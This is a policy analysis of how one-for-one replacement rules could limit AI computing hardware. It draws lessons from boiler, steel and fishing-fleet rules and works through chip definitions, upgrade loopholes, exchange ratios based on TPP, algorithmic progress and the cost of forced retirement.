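*Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, estimates the exemption's effect using data on both state and federal sulphur rules. The exemption cut a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, and added about 1,150 hours of operation a year. The retirement figures imply an annual retirement rate of about 4% without the exemption and 1.6% with it. If those rates stayed constant, 44% of boilers would still be running after 20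 years without the exemption, compared with 72% with it.

The direction of the effect seems more certain than its size. The 2022 draft estimated the effect on retirement at 1.5 points and the extra operation at about 800 hours. It put the damage from additional sulphur dioxide at $65 billion for 1998, while the published version gives at most $2.5 billion a year. Not every industry responds this way. Among commercial printers and paint makers, economists have found no significant difference in equipment age between states with and without such exemptions.

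### China's steel capacity swaps

Since 2014, China has had a full replacement rule for steel, under which steelmakers must retire old capacity before they can build new furnaces. *Can China's new steel capacity rules accelerate its green transition?*, from the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), traces the policy to concern about overcapacity and air pollution. The industry ministry has since raised the minimum ratios of tonnes retired to tonnes added.

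| Rule | Main air-pollution regions | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 2021 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 2026 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The ministry explained the 2021 increase by saying the previous ratio was "a bit low" and had made it hard to limit output growth, according to Fastmarkets' *China’s stricter steel capacity swap ratios to cool overheated raw materials markets*.

Officials determine a new furnace's capacity by looking up its size in a table, rather than by measuring its output. In MIIT's 2021 rule, *钢铁行业产能置换实施办法*, a blast furnace of 1,000 cubic metres counts as 1 million tonnes a year and one of 1,500 cubic metres as 1.33 million. For older furnaces, officials use the capacity on a list that provinces and the state-assets regulator filed in 2016. The owner has to dismantle the old furnace before the new one starts production, so that the old one cannot be restarted. A renovation that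 leaves the type, size and number of furnaces unchanged needs only a one-for-one swap.

Cuts in registered capacity did not always reduce production. Suppose an owner retires two furnaces of 1,000 cubic metres and builds one of 1,500. The ratio is 1.5, and registered capacity falls by a third. But if one old furnace had been idle for years while the other ran at its rated capacity, output could rise by a third, from 1 million tonnes to 1.33 million. CREA reports that some projects did retire underused or long-idle plants, and that the new plants were often more productive than the old ones.

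Owners also treated the right to build as an asset in itself. China Policy's *new steel rules sunset capacity trading, push consolidation* (2026) cites Xiao Bangguo, head of a metallurgical planning institute, as saying that companies split quotas, moved them between projects and held them unused for long periods. The ministry suspended new approvals in August 2024 and issued a stricter rule on 18 May 2026. Caixin's *China Tightens Steel Capacity Swap Rules as Profits Shrink* (2026) says the new rule is meant to close loopholes that had let capacity persist or even expand.

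The ministry's explanation in China Electronics News, *提升产能治理精准化水平，加快促进钢铁行业减量提质* (2026), shows which loopholes it wanted to close. Replacement plans now expire after 24 months unless construction has begun. Capacity belonging to long-idle "zombie" companies does not count. Stainless-steel makers may install only as many alloy-melting furnaces as their process needs, because extra furnaces could be used to make ordinary steel. After two years, companies may transfer capacity to one another only through a genuine merger, which carries a lower ratio of 1.25. A company cannot qualify by splitting itself into several legal entities and merging them again. The lower ratio gives steelmakers a reason to merge, and a similar discount for AI chips would favour the largest companies.

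The evidence that total capacity fell is weak. CREA counts about 400 million tonnes of new blast-furnace capacity in plans approved between 2017 and 2024, and concludes that the policy did more to modernise the industry than to change how it makes steel. The OECD's *Global steelmaking capacity reaches new highs* puts world capacity in 2025 at 1.3% above its 2021 level, but a world total doesn't show the effect of China's rule. It is too early to judge the 2026 version of the rule. Nearly a month after it took effect, CREA had found no entirely new replacement plans.

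### The European fishing fleet

The EU's 2013 fisheries regulation requires a member state to withdraw at least as much fishing capacity as it plans to add before adding it. The regulation also caps the capacity of each country's fleet. If a government paid an owner to scrap a boat, nobody can use that boat's capacity to bring in another, since public money would otherwise help pay for the replacement.

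The regulation measures capacity in gross tonnage, which reflects a vessel's volume, and in kilowatts of engine power. Power matters because a stronger engine can tow a larger net, but power is easy to understate. A manufacturer can limit a large engine's output and certify it at the lower figure, and a mechanic can later remove the limit. Inspectors for a 2019 study commissioned by the European Commission found engines that exceeded their certified power, but they checked too few boats to estimate undeclared power across the fleet.

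The registered fleet has shrunk in both tonnage and engine power (kilowatts), although publicly funded scrapping accounts for some of the decline. In 2011 the European Court of Auditors criticised tonnage and engine power as measures because they fail to reflect how well a vessel can catch fish. Better sonar and nets can increase the catch without any increase in engine power.

### Design lessons for AI

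A rule for AI hardware should add up changes from a fixed starting point, much as SALT II measured each silo against its original volume. If $c_i$ is the cost of each upgrade since the baseline and $V$ is the cost of a comparable new system, the system would count as new once

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i}{V} > 0.5,$$

however long the owner waits between upgrades. The 50% is only the Clean Air Act's figure, and a different one might suit computers better. A total that never resets will eventually catch almost any machine that its owner keeps repairing, so the rule would need a list of excluded parts, such as fans and cables.

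Owners should also get credit only for retiring capacity that they were using. If a cluster of chips ran at 20% of its capacity over the previous year, retiring it could earn 20% of the full credit. But an owner who knew this in advance could run pointless jobs on old chips to raise the figure. Regulators could reduce the problem by using records from before they announced the rule, where such records exist.

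Choosing what to measure is harder. Furnace volume and certified engine power are convenient because an official can read them from a document, but the equipment can perform very differently in use. A chip's rated speed has the same weakness. Regulators could test a sample of machines under full load and update their capacity tables when the results drift from the ratings. As the fishing engines show, they would also need to check for settings that hold a machine below its real capacity during the test.

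## What counts as an AI chip, and when a repaired or upgraded chip is new

A replacement rule for chips has to define which chips it covers, and when a change to a covered chip counts as adding a new one. If it covers too few chips, owners will add the kinds it leaves out, much as navies built cruisers when a treaty limited battleships. If it counts repaired chips as new, a company could have to scrap a working chip each time it fixes a broken one.

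### Purpose, process or performance

One way to define an AI chip is by what its designer meant it for. In the MIRI draft treaty, Scher and colleagues define AI chips as specialised integrated circuits designed primarily for AI, but also include hardware designed for other uses that can be effectively repurposed. That addition makes the definition almost open-ended, and the draft leaves the precise wording to a future annex. Evidence of purpose also comes mostly from the seller, who could describe a chip differently to get a different classification. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the US government published in January 2025 and has since rescinded, required some exporters to submit a data sheet or other document showing how a chip was designed and marketed, according to the copy in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

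Another way to define an AI chip is by manufacturing process. Chipmakers name each generation of their technology in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. The MIRI draft calls any chip made at 28 nanometres or below an "advanced computer chip". That technology dates from about 2011, so the category includes the main processors in most phones and laptops. The category may help inspectors decide which factories to watch, but it is far too broad for deciding which chips owners must retire.

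A factory that makes chips to other companies' designs may not know what they are for, so US export controls rely on a presumption based on the manufacturing process. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the factory must generally presume that an advanced logic chip made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below is a controlled data-centre chip. It can rebut this with a data sheet from a designer the bureau trusts or, if the packaging meets certain conditions, by attesting that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion). In November 2026 the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reduced the ways to rebut the presumption for designers in countries that need a licence for advanced AI chips. A replacement rule could likewise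 treat large, advanced chips as AI chips until someone shows otherwise.

The export controls then define the chips themselves by performance. Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that does 600 trillion 8-bit operations. The H100's TPP is 15,824. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, in square millimetres. The bureau's text of February 2025 sets these limits:

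| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter controls | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Stricter controls | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lighter controls | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Lighter controls | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Below a TPP of 4,800, the limits do not apply to chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres.

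Scher and colleagues accept that there is no clear line between AI chips and other chips, so their draft limits the size of clusters instead. Outside monitored facilities, the limit is the equivalent of 16 H100s, counting any chips that could train or run AI. An owner exceeds it if their chips' total TPP is above 253,184 or their total memory is above 1,280 gigabytes. Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, have connections between servers totalling more than 25 gigabits per second, or are networked to work on a job together. Three servers with eight H100s each in the same building would exceed the limit. The version of the draft on the website If Anyone Builds It has no memory limit, which makes a large difference for some chips.

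### Chips designed to fit under the limits

The first US export limits on AI chips, from October 2022, were based on both a chip's speed and how quickly it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 that exchanged data more slowly. A year later, the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced those limits with simpler ones, and Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under them.

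| | H100 | H20 | Limit the H20 had to stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 989 | 148 | None |
| TPP | 15,824 | 2,368 | 2,400 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 96 | None |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 4.0 | None |

The H20's TPP is about 1% below the limit. Its density is low partly because Nvidia used a die as large as the H100's and disabled much of it, and the formula includes the idle area. The H20 has 15% of the H100's speed, but it has more memory and can read from it faster, which helps a lot when running a finished model. An owner would need 107 H20s to exceed the MIRI cluster limit if it were measured by TPP, but only 14 if it were measured by memory.

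In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China after all. Later limits took memory into account. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of exports to China for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It gives AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900, as an example, so the bureau seems to have fitted the limit to an existing product. An independent US laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the exporter must explain any change in the chip model's specifications since its launch. Both requirements would be useful in a replacement rule.

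### Repairs, upgrades and moves

A change should count as an addition if it brings into use computing capacity that the baseline did not include. Regulators could test for this by checking serial numbers, measuring performance, or calculating the share of parts replaced, as the Clean Air Act's 50% test does for power plants. None of these tests works in every case.

| Case | Serial number | Measured performance | Share of parts replaced |
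|---|---|---|---|
| Repair with salvaged parts | Works if it identifies the die | Cannot show where the parts came from | Often wrong |
| Added memory | Wrong | Works if it includes memory | Unreliable |
| Speed unlocked by firmware | Wrong | Works unless the owner relocks the chip | Wrong |
| Several dies in one package | Wrong | Works | Does not apply |
| Chip moved between servers | Works | Works | Wrong if applied to the server |
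| Gaming card used for AI | Wrong if the register omits gaming cards | Works | Wrong |

Repairs can add to a company's declared total if broken chips are no longer counted. Suppose a company has declared 1,000 chips, 60 of them fail, and the rule lets it buy 60 replacements. If technicians then use parts from 20 of the dead chips to repair the other 40, the company has 1,040 working chips. The MIRI draft would prevent this by counting broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction. It also prohibits salvage without permission, which may be stricter than necessary, because repairs cannot raise the number of working chips above the declared total if broken chips are still counted.

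For repairs, the serial number has to belong to the die, because a technician can solder a working processor onto another circuit board, and the board's label would then identify the wrong chip. The share of parts replaced is a poor test of whether a repaired chip is new, because the processor and its memory make up most of the cost. Fitting a processor salvaged from another rack could exceed 50% of the cost without changing the company's total.

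Added memory is harder to notice. Workshops in China have doubled the memory of Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card from 24 to 48 gigabytes. The card's serial number and TPP stay the same, but it can hold a model about twice as large. Under the MIRI limits, an owner could keep 47 of the original cards together without monitoring, but only 26 of the modified ones. On most data-centre chips the memory is sealed into the same package as the processor, so owners can't easily add more, but manufacturers can. Nvidia's H200 has the same processing speed as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so a company that exchanged H100s for H200s would appear to gain nothing under a rule that counted only operations.

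Firmware, the built-in software that controls a device, can raise performance without any new parts. In 2021 Nvidia sold the RTX 3060 gaming card with a limiter that roughly halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, then accidentally released a driver that removed the limit. A similar update to 1,000 AI chips locked to half speed could give their owner the equivalent of 500 more full-speed chips overnight. The safest approach is to count every chip from the start at the highest speed its hardware can reach. The US formula is ambiguous because it uses the theoretical maximum but assumes this is the highest figure the manufacturer claims. Regulators could accept a lower figure if the manufacturer had permanently disabled part of the chip, such as by blowing microscopic fuses.

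Ordinary software updates should not make a chip count as new. If inspectors timed a real AI job, a better program would make the chip seem faster. Timing a fixed, simple calculation, such as multiplying large matrices, would be a better test.

Manufacturers increasingly put several dies in one package, so counting packages or dies can misrepresent a chip's computing power. Nvidia's B200 has two large processor dies and more than twice the H100's TPP, but both chips count as one package. AMD's MI300X has eight computing dies to the H100's one, but is only about 1.3 times as fast. The US rule adds up the TPP of all the processing units in a chip, which works for both designs.

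Moving a chip to another server doesn't change the total number of chips, but it can bring chips under the rule. For example, two sites with 12 H100s each are below the MIRI limit, but combining them into one site would exceed it. The draft therefore requires 14 days' notice and approval before anyone moves AI chips. The US rule of November 2026 has a similar provision for data centres that supply computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. It requires a licence for chips used in a data centre that supplies more than 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centres count together and that the requirement also covers later changes in how the chips are used.

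Gaming cards are hard to classify because the same product can be used for games or in an AI cluster. The RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,300, a third of the H100's and above the 4,800 limit that applies even to chips not meant for data centres. Nvidia made a slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700. Under a replacement rule, a gaming card that enters a data centre should count as an addition whatever its age. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how to enforce AI agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) leave consumer graphics processors out of scope and suggest further research on whether people could use them to break an agreement. A limit based on cluster size would at least cover anyone who put 48 RTX 4090s together.

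### Counting dies, modules or racks

Dies are the hardest unit to tamper with. A manufacturer can build a unique identifier into each one, and a repair shop cannot take apart two dies to make a third. The manufacturer also knows how many it produced. But an inspector usually has to power up the chip to read the identifier, which may be impossible if the chip no longer works.

A module consists of a processor package, with its memory, mounted on a board. The module is a convenient unit for measuring capacity because owners buy and replace modules, and manufacturers publish each module's speed and memory. Its weakness as a unit is that technicians can move the package to another board.

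Racks are the easiest unit to count. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack holds 72 processor packages, so 100,000 packages fill about 1,400 racks. But under a rule that counts racks, an owner could replace every processor in a rack without adding to the count, and could not retire ten processors without giving up the other 62. The number of processors in a rack also depends on what one counts. In 2025 Nvidia announced a future rack as the NVL144, counting both dies in each of its 72 packages, but later went back to counting packages and called the rack the NVL72.

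### A definition that works in most cases

The most workable definition would cover every processor, whatever its purpose, in a cluster above a set total of operations or memory. Owners would register each module under the identifiers of its dies, along with its TPP, memory capacity, memory bandwidth and speed of connection to other chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security already requires these four figures from exporters who want case-by-case review. A chip would count as new if its dies were not on the register, or if any of the four figures rose more than 5% above the registered value. SALT II allowed the same margin for changes to missiles.

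An owner who upgraded a registered chip would have to retire only enough old capacity to match the increase. If the owner had to match the upgraded chip's full capacity, they might as well buy a new chip. The rule would also need separate totals for operations and memory, so that replacing H100s with H200s counted as a gain in memory.

Inspectors would have little chance of finding some of the chips this definition covers, such as small numbers of gaming cards that people could pool over the internet. TPP could also become a worse measure of what a chip can do. It gives a 4-bit operation a quarter of the weight of a 16-bit one. If developers learned to do the same work with 4-bit operations, a chip that runs them four times as fast as 16-bit ones could do four times the work with no change in its TPP. The 5% margin might also need adjusting, because chips of the same design vary and their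 speed depends on cooling. Regulators would have to test a large sample of ordinary chips before they could tell a small upgrade from normal variation.

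## How many new chips an old one is worth

A one-for-one replacement rule can count chips, megawatts, or units of computing power. Depending on the unit, an owner can comply and still triple its computing power, or gain none. Regulators therefore have to choose a unit before a ratio, and every unit in common use leaves out something that matters to owners.

### Converting chips to a common unit

The usual starting point is TPP, the measure of processing performance in US export controls. Its full formula in the Bureau of Industry and Security rule is

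$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}.$$

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which the industry counts as two operations, so the formula includes a 2. The bit length is the length of the longer number being multiplied. If a chip works at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest value among them. Manufacturers often advertise a higher speed for sparse matrices, where the chip can skip many of the zeros, but the formula uses only the speed for dense ones.

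Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is $312 \times 16 = 4{,}992$, against 15,824 for the H100. To express a mixed stock in H100-equivalents, a regulator multiplies the number $n_i$ of each type of chip by its TPP, adds up the results and divides by the H100's TPP:

$$\text{H100-equivalents} = \frac{\sum_i n_i \times \text{TPP}_i}{15{,}824}.$$

One A100 is therefore worth about 0.32 of an H100.

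### Replacing 100,000 A100s

Suppose a company owns 100,000 A100s, which Nvidia began shipping in 2020, and wants to replace them all with H100s, which followed in late 2022. *Hardware Assumptions and Units*, an engineering reference, lists the A100 at 400 watts and the H100 at 700. The old chips amount to 31,547 H100-equivalents and draw 40 megawatts at full load, before counting the rest of the servers and the cooling. How many H100s the company may have depends on the rule:

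| Rule | A100s retired per H100 | H100s allowed | Computing power compared with before | Power drawn by the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal number of chips | 1 | 100,000 | 3.17 times | 70 MW |
| Equal electrical power | 1.75 | 57,142 | 1.81 times | 40 MW |
| Equal computing power | 3.17 | 31,547 | The same | 22 MW |
| 1.5 units of computing power retired per unit added | 4.75 | 21,031 | 0.67 times | 15 MW |

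A rule that counts chips would hardly restrain this company. The company would need another 30 megawatts to power the new chips, so it would probably run out of electricity before it reached the rule's limit.

Equal power is a more practical unit to measure, because a meter at the edge of the site can track it without anyone opening a server. But chips do more work per watt with each generation, and the gain depends heavily on the type of work. Nvidia claims that its GB300 systems, introduced in 2025, do up to 15 times as much work per megawatt as H200 systems when running one large model, and up to 80 times as much when running another. These are Nvidia's best cases on a single test, which replays recorded coding sessions. Even so, a rule that held total power constant would clearly leave a lot of room for computing capacity to grow.

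A rule meant to stop growth would naturally require a company to retire as much computing power as it adds. Requiring 1.5 times as much, the ratio China now applies to steel, would shrink the company's total by a third if it replaced all its chips. The number of old chips per new one would change with each new product, so a regulator would have to publish and update a conversion table.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a similar conversion for a different kind of limit. AI companies would regularly disclose how they divide their computing power between research, customers and other uses. Each company would convert its different chips into a single unit, publish the conversion ratios, and have an outside auditor check the disclosure. Under a replacement rule, the regulator should probably set the ratios itself, because a company that set them would in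 effect decide how many new chips it could buy.

### What a single number leaves out

Old and new chips swapped at equal TPP can still differ greatly in other ways. The table compares the old A100s with the H100s that an equal-TPP rule would allow, and with the same number of H200s, which have the same TPP as H100s but more memory.

| Total across all chips | 100,000 A100s | 31,547 H100s | 31,547 H200s |
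|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second (quintillions) | 31.2 | 31.2 | 31.2 |
| 8-bit floating-point operations per second (quintillions) | Not supported | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| Memory (petabytes) | 8.0 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| Memory bandwidth (petabytes per second) | 200 | 106 | 151 |
| Bandwidth between chips in a server (petabytes per second) | 60 | 28 | 28 |

With H100s, the company would lose more than two-thirds of its memory and almost half its memory bandwidth. How much this matters depends on what the company uses the chips for. In training, a chip processes many passages of text at once and uses each weight many times after fetching it from memory, so the main limits are usually arithmetic and the connections between chips. A finished model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chips must reread the weights at each step, so memory bandwidth is often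 the main limit.

The chips also need enough memory to hold the model's weights. A model with a trillion four-bit weights takes up about half a terabyte, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*. That requires at least seven H100s but only four H200s, not counting the memory needed to store the context of each conversation. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that for AI agents, which carry out long tasks and build up a lot of context, memory capacity can be the limit even when the chip's arithmetic units and memory bandwidth are underused. Manufacturers already offer memory capacity as a separate choice. PCQuest's *AMD challenges Nvidia with new Instinct MI400 GPUs* describes two AMD chips with the same computing power and memory bandwidth, one with 288 gigabytes of memory and the other with 432.

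So the swap from A100s to H100s is a bad deal for a company that mainly serves customers. With newer chips, comparing arithmetic alone has the opposite effect and undervalues the new chip. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) of the research organisation Epoch AI compares chips by memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. His index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones, according to the Russian news article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). On this index, one GB300 is worth eight H200s.

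By TPP, a GB300 is worth only 3.8 H200s, rather than eight. Tom's Hardware gives its dense 4-bit speed as 15,000 trillion operations per second, which makes its TPP 60,000. An owner who retired 3.8 H200s for each new GB300 would keep total TPP level and, if the index is right, could serve twice as many requests. But the index is only an estimate. When Epoch checked it against a large open model called Kimi K3, the GB300's real throughput was about half the estimate. The eightfold ratio could still be right if the H200 falls short by a similar proportion.

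The gap is already visible in the total stock of chips. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that capacity for serving agents grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold. Epoch expects growth to slow, partly because the change from the H200's generation to the GB300's was unusually large.

Low-precision arithmetic causes errors in both directions when chips are compared by TPP. If the company's engineers can train in 8 bits without losing quality, their 31,547 H100s will do twice as many operations as the old A100s did, with no change in TPP.

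The formula may overvalue OpenAI's inference chip, Jalapeño, for training. The chip is worth about 3.4 H100s at its 4-bit speed but only 1.7 at its 8-bit speed. The formula uses the higher figure, although Tom's Hardware doubts that the 4-bit format is good enough for training. An owner who wanted the chip for training could have to retire twice as many H100s as its 8-bit speed would justify.

Some chips do not fit these comparisons. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that companies such as Groq and Cerebras build memory into the processor, so the usual figure for off-chip memory bandwidth is a poor measure of what their chips can do. It also argues that one operation can accomplish more on some architectures than on others.

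The US government has already had to abandon one measure of this kind, which its export controls used to rate computers in millions of theoretical operations per second. Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the formula had not kept up with changes in computer design, and rated machines built from cheap, widely available processors as equal to specialised ones of greater military importance. A replacement rule for AI chips would probably need a new formula eventually too. Changing it would be harder than changing an export limit, because the regulator would have to recalculate every owner's baseline, and some owners' old chips would then entitle them to fewer new ones.

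If regulators keep separate totals for operations, memory and other properties, owners have to retire enough old chips that none of the totals rises. In the A100 example, the operations total would set the number, at 3.17 A100s per H100. For a GB300, inference capacity might set it, at eight H200s. This is safe, but owners would lose capacity on every other measure, and many would keep their old chips. A single number that is generous to owners would work better for a rule meant to get unmonitorable chips out of use.

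### How fast the exchange rate moves

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that computing power per chip in the ten leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 1.6 a year between 2019 and 2025. The general trend for AI chips was slower, a factor of 1.38 a year for 16-bit arithmetic, probably because the largest systems use the best chips. At those rates, an owner who replaced chips one for one would have 5 to 10 times as much computing power after five years. Performance per watt in the leading systems grew by a factor of 1.34 a year, so an owner who instead kept electrical power constant would have about 4.3 times as much computing power after five years.

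More recent figures suggest little slowing. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates that the TPP a buyer gets for each dollar grew about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. Growth was only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300. Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, was up to twice as fast per chip as the GB300 in an industry training benchmark, according to ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1*. A regulator that updated its conversion table only every few years could therefore be badly wrong about the newest chips.

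Better software makes old chips faster too. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that in the same benchmark, it raised results on unchanged hardware by about 20% for AMD and by 20% to 85% for Nvidia, depending on the model.

### Better algorithms

Developers also keep finding better model designs, training methods and data that let them train an equally good model with less computation. If the computation needed falls by two-thirds each year, a fixed stock of chips can do the work of three times as many after one year and nine times as many after two. In the example, the company would still have 31,547 H100-equivalents after two years, but could train a model that would have needed about 284,000 with the old methods. That model would be less than nine times as capable, because each further gain in capability usually takes a much larger increase in computation.

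The estimate of about three times a year comes mainly from Ho and colleagues (2024). In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, they compared models from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of text prediction. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given score halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The interval makes a large difference to a level stock:

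| Time for the computation needed to halve | Gain after one year | Gain after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 28 times |

The true rate today could lie outside this range. The data end in 2023, before developers began relying heavily on reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, and they measure how well models predict text rather than how well they do useful work. Prices have fallen much faster, with Epoch AI estimating that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has dropped by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task. But prices also reflect cheaper hardware, competition, and small models trained on the outputs of large ones, so these figures probably overstate the progress in algorithms.

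Algorithmic gains may also be slower under a hardware limit. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the past improvement came from changes that help more as training runs get larger, and that small models had improved much more slowly. If that is right, gains should be smaller than the historical average when the stock of chips stays level. Researchers would also have less computing power for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Nobody seems to know how large either effect would be.

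A hardware limit would still be useful. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If hardware and algorithmic trends both continued for two years, together they would increase what developers could do by a factor of 81. If the stock stayed level, algorithms alone would increase it by a factor of 9. A replacement rule would therefore remove about half of the growth on a logarithmic scale, which is a large reduction, but AI would continue to advance.

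### A ratio that would hold capability level

To cancel out a threefold gain in algorithms, the stock would have to shrink to a third of its size each year. Suppose an owner retires a share $x$ of its capacity during the year and replaces it at a ratio of $r$. It then needs

$$1 - x + \frac{x}{r} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

If the owner replaces everything in one year, $x = 1$ and the ratio has to be 3. If it replaces 80%, the ratio has to be 6. If it retires two-thirds, it cannot buy anything, and below two-thirds no ratio is high enough. Epoch AI puts the typical life of an AI chip at 3 to 6 years, so in a steady state owners would normally retire between a sixth and a third of their chips each year.

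An exchange ratio only takes effect when someone buys a chip. An owner who buys no chips doesn't have to retire any, and still benefits from every new algorithm. A high ratio makes this worse by discouraging purchases. To keep capability constant, the rule would have to force owners to retire chips on a schedule, whether or not they wanted new ones. The company in the example would have to go from 31,547 H100-equivalents to 10,516 after one year and 3,505 after two. The exchange ratio would contribute very little to these cuts.

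No government seems likely to adopt such a schedule. The cuts would affect customers as well as research, since the same chips serve both. Regulators would also have to set the rate of cuts before they knew the rate of progress. If they assumed a threefold gain and the true figure was 5.3, after two years the remaining chips could do about three times as much as the whole stock could at the start. If the true figure was 1.8, they could do only about a third as much, and owners would have scrapped far more chips than necessary.

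If algorithms improve threefold each year, replacing an entire stock at a lower ratio of 1.5 to 1 would cancel out about four and a half months of that progress. Across Ho and colleagues' range of rates, the delay would be roughly three to eight months.

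## What makes an old chip due for retirement, and who pays

A rule could make an old chip due for retirement when it reaches a certain age, when its owner buys a new one, or when chips with built-in monitoring arrive. Any of these triggers could force out chips that still earn money. The cost depends on how long AI chips last, which investors have been arguing about since late 2025.

### How long AI chips stay in use

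Depreciation spreads a machine's cost over the years its owner expects to use it, so a company that assumes a longer life reports higher profits at first. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused technology companies of assuming lives that were too long. *What happens to old AI chips* (Ma, 2025) reports his estimate that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. At the time, Alphabet spread the cost of its servers over six years. Meta had recently lengthened its period to five and a half years, while Amazon had cut the period for some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of change in AI.

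Old chips keep working after Nvidia brings out new products, which Burry pointed out it does every two to three years. The research firm Alpine Macro replied to him that Google was still running seven- and eight-year-old TPUs, its own AI chips, at full capacity, and that better software had made Nvidia's A100 two to three times as fast as at its launch. Microsoft's cloud service kept renting out Nvidia's V100 until September 2025, about eight years after its launch. The TPUs and V100s lasted longer than the 3 to 6 years that Epoch AI calls typical, but these examples don't show how many other chips their owners had already scrapped.

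Breakdowns alone would remove chips from use slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips and faulty chip memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. That rate is equivalent to about 9% of the chips failing per year. Some of the chips presumably worked again after a restart or repair, but even if none did, more than half would last six years.

Rental prices better show when a chip stops being worth running. An H100 cost about $8 an hour to rent in 2023 and about $2 by late 2025. The essay *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* argues that an H100 able to do the work of a human software engineer should rent for over $250,000 a year, about 15 times the going rate. That implies a going rate of about $17,000 a year, or $1.90 an hour, so the price seems to have stopped falling for now.

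### The cost of scrapping one generation

Suppose an owner rents out an H100 80% of the time, for $13,600 a year, and spends $1,600 a year on electricity and upkeep. Suppose also that rents fall by 30% a year, the rate at which Astral Codex Ten says the price of computing power falls. The chip's net earnings in year $t$ are then

$$13{,}600 \times 0.7^{\,t-1} - 1{,}600.$$

They start at $12,000 and reach zero in the seventh year, when a sensible owner would switch the chip off without any rule. A rule that forces it out earlier costs the owner whatever it would have earned in between. Nvidia said in October 2025 that it had shipped about 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, outside China. If all of them earned as much as this H100, the costs would be:

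| When the rule forces the chips out | Lost earnings per chip | Lost earnings for 4 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Now | $30,400 | $122 billion |
| After 1 year | $18,400 | $74 billion |
| After 2 years | $10,500 | $42 billion |
| After 3 years | $5,400 | $22 billion |
| After 4 years | $2,400 | $9 billion |

Waiting two years would cut the cost by about two-thirds. The figure in the first row is probably somewhat high, because the oldest H100s would have to run for nine or ten years to earn the full amount. But the result depends mostly on rents. If rents stayed level, each chip would earn $12,000 for each year it kept working. If they rose 15-fold, which the essay describes as possible, losing the whole generation for one year would cost about $800 billion.

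Customers would also lose, because removing millions of chips at once would raise the price of the rest. Owners who kept their chips would gain from the higher price.

### Retirement at a fixed age

An age limit is the simplest trigger to apply because the manufacturer's records show each chip's production date. It also prevents owners from delaying retirement by not buying new chips. Such a limit would be stricter than the Washington Naval Treaty's 20-year rule, which allowed navies to replace old battleships but did not require them to.

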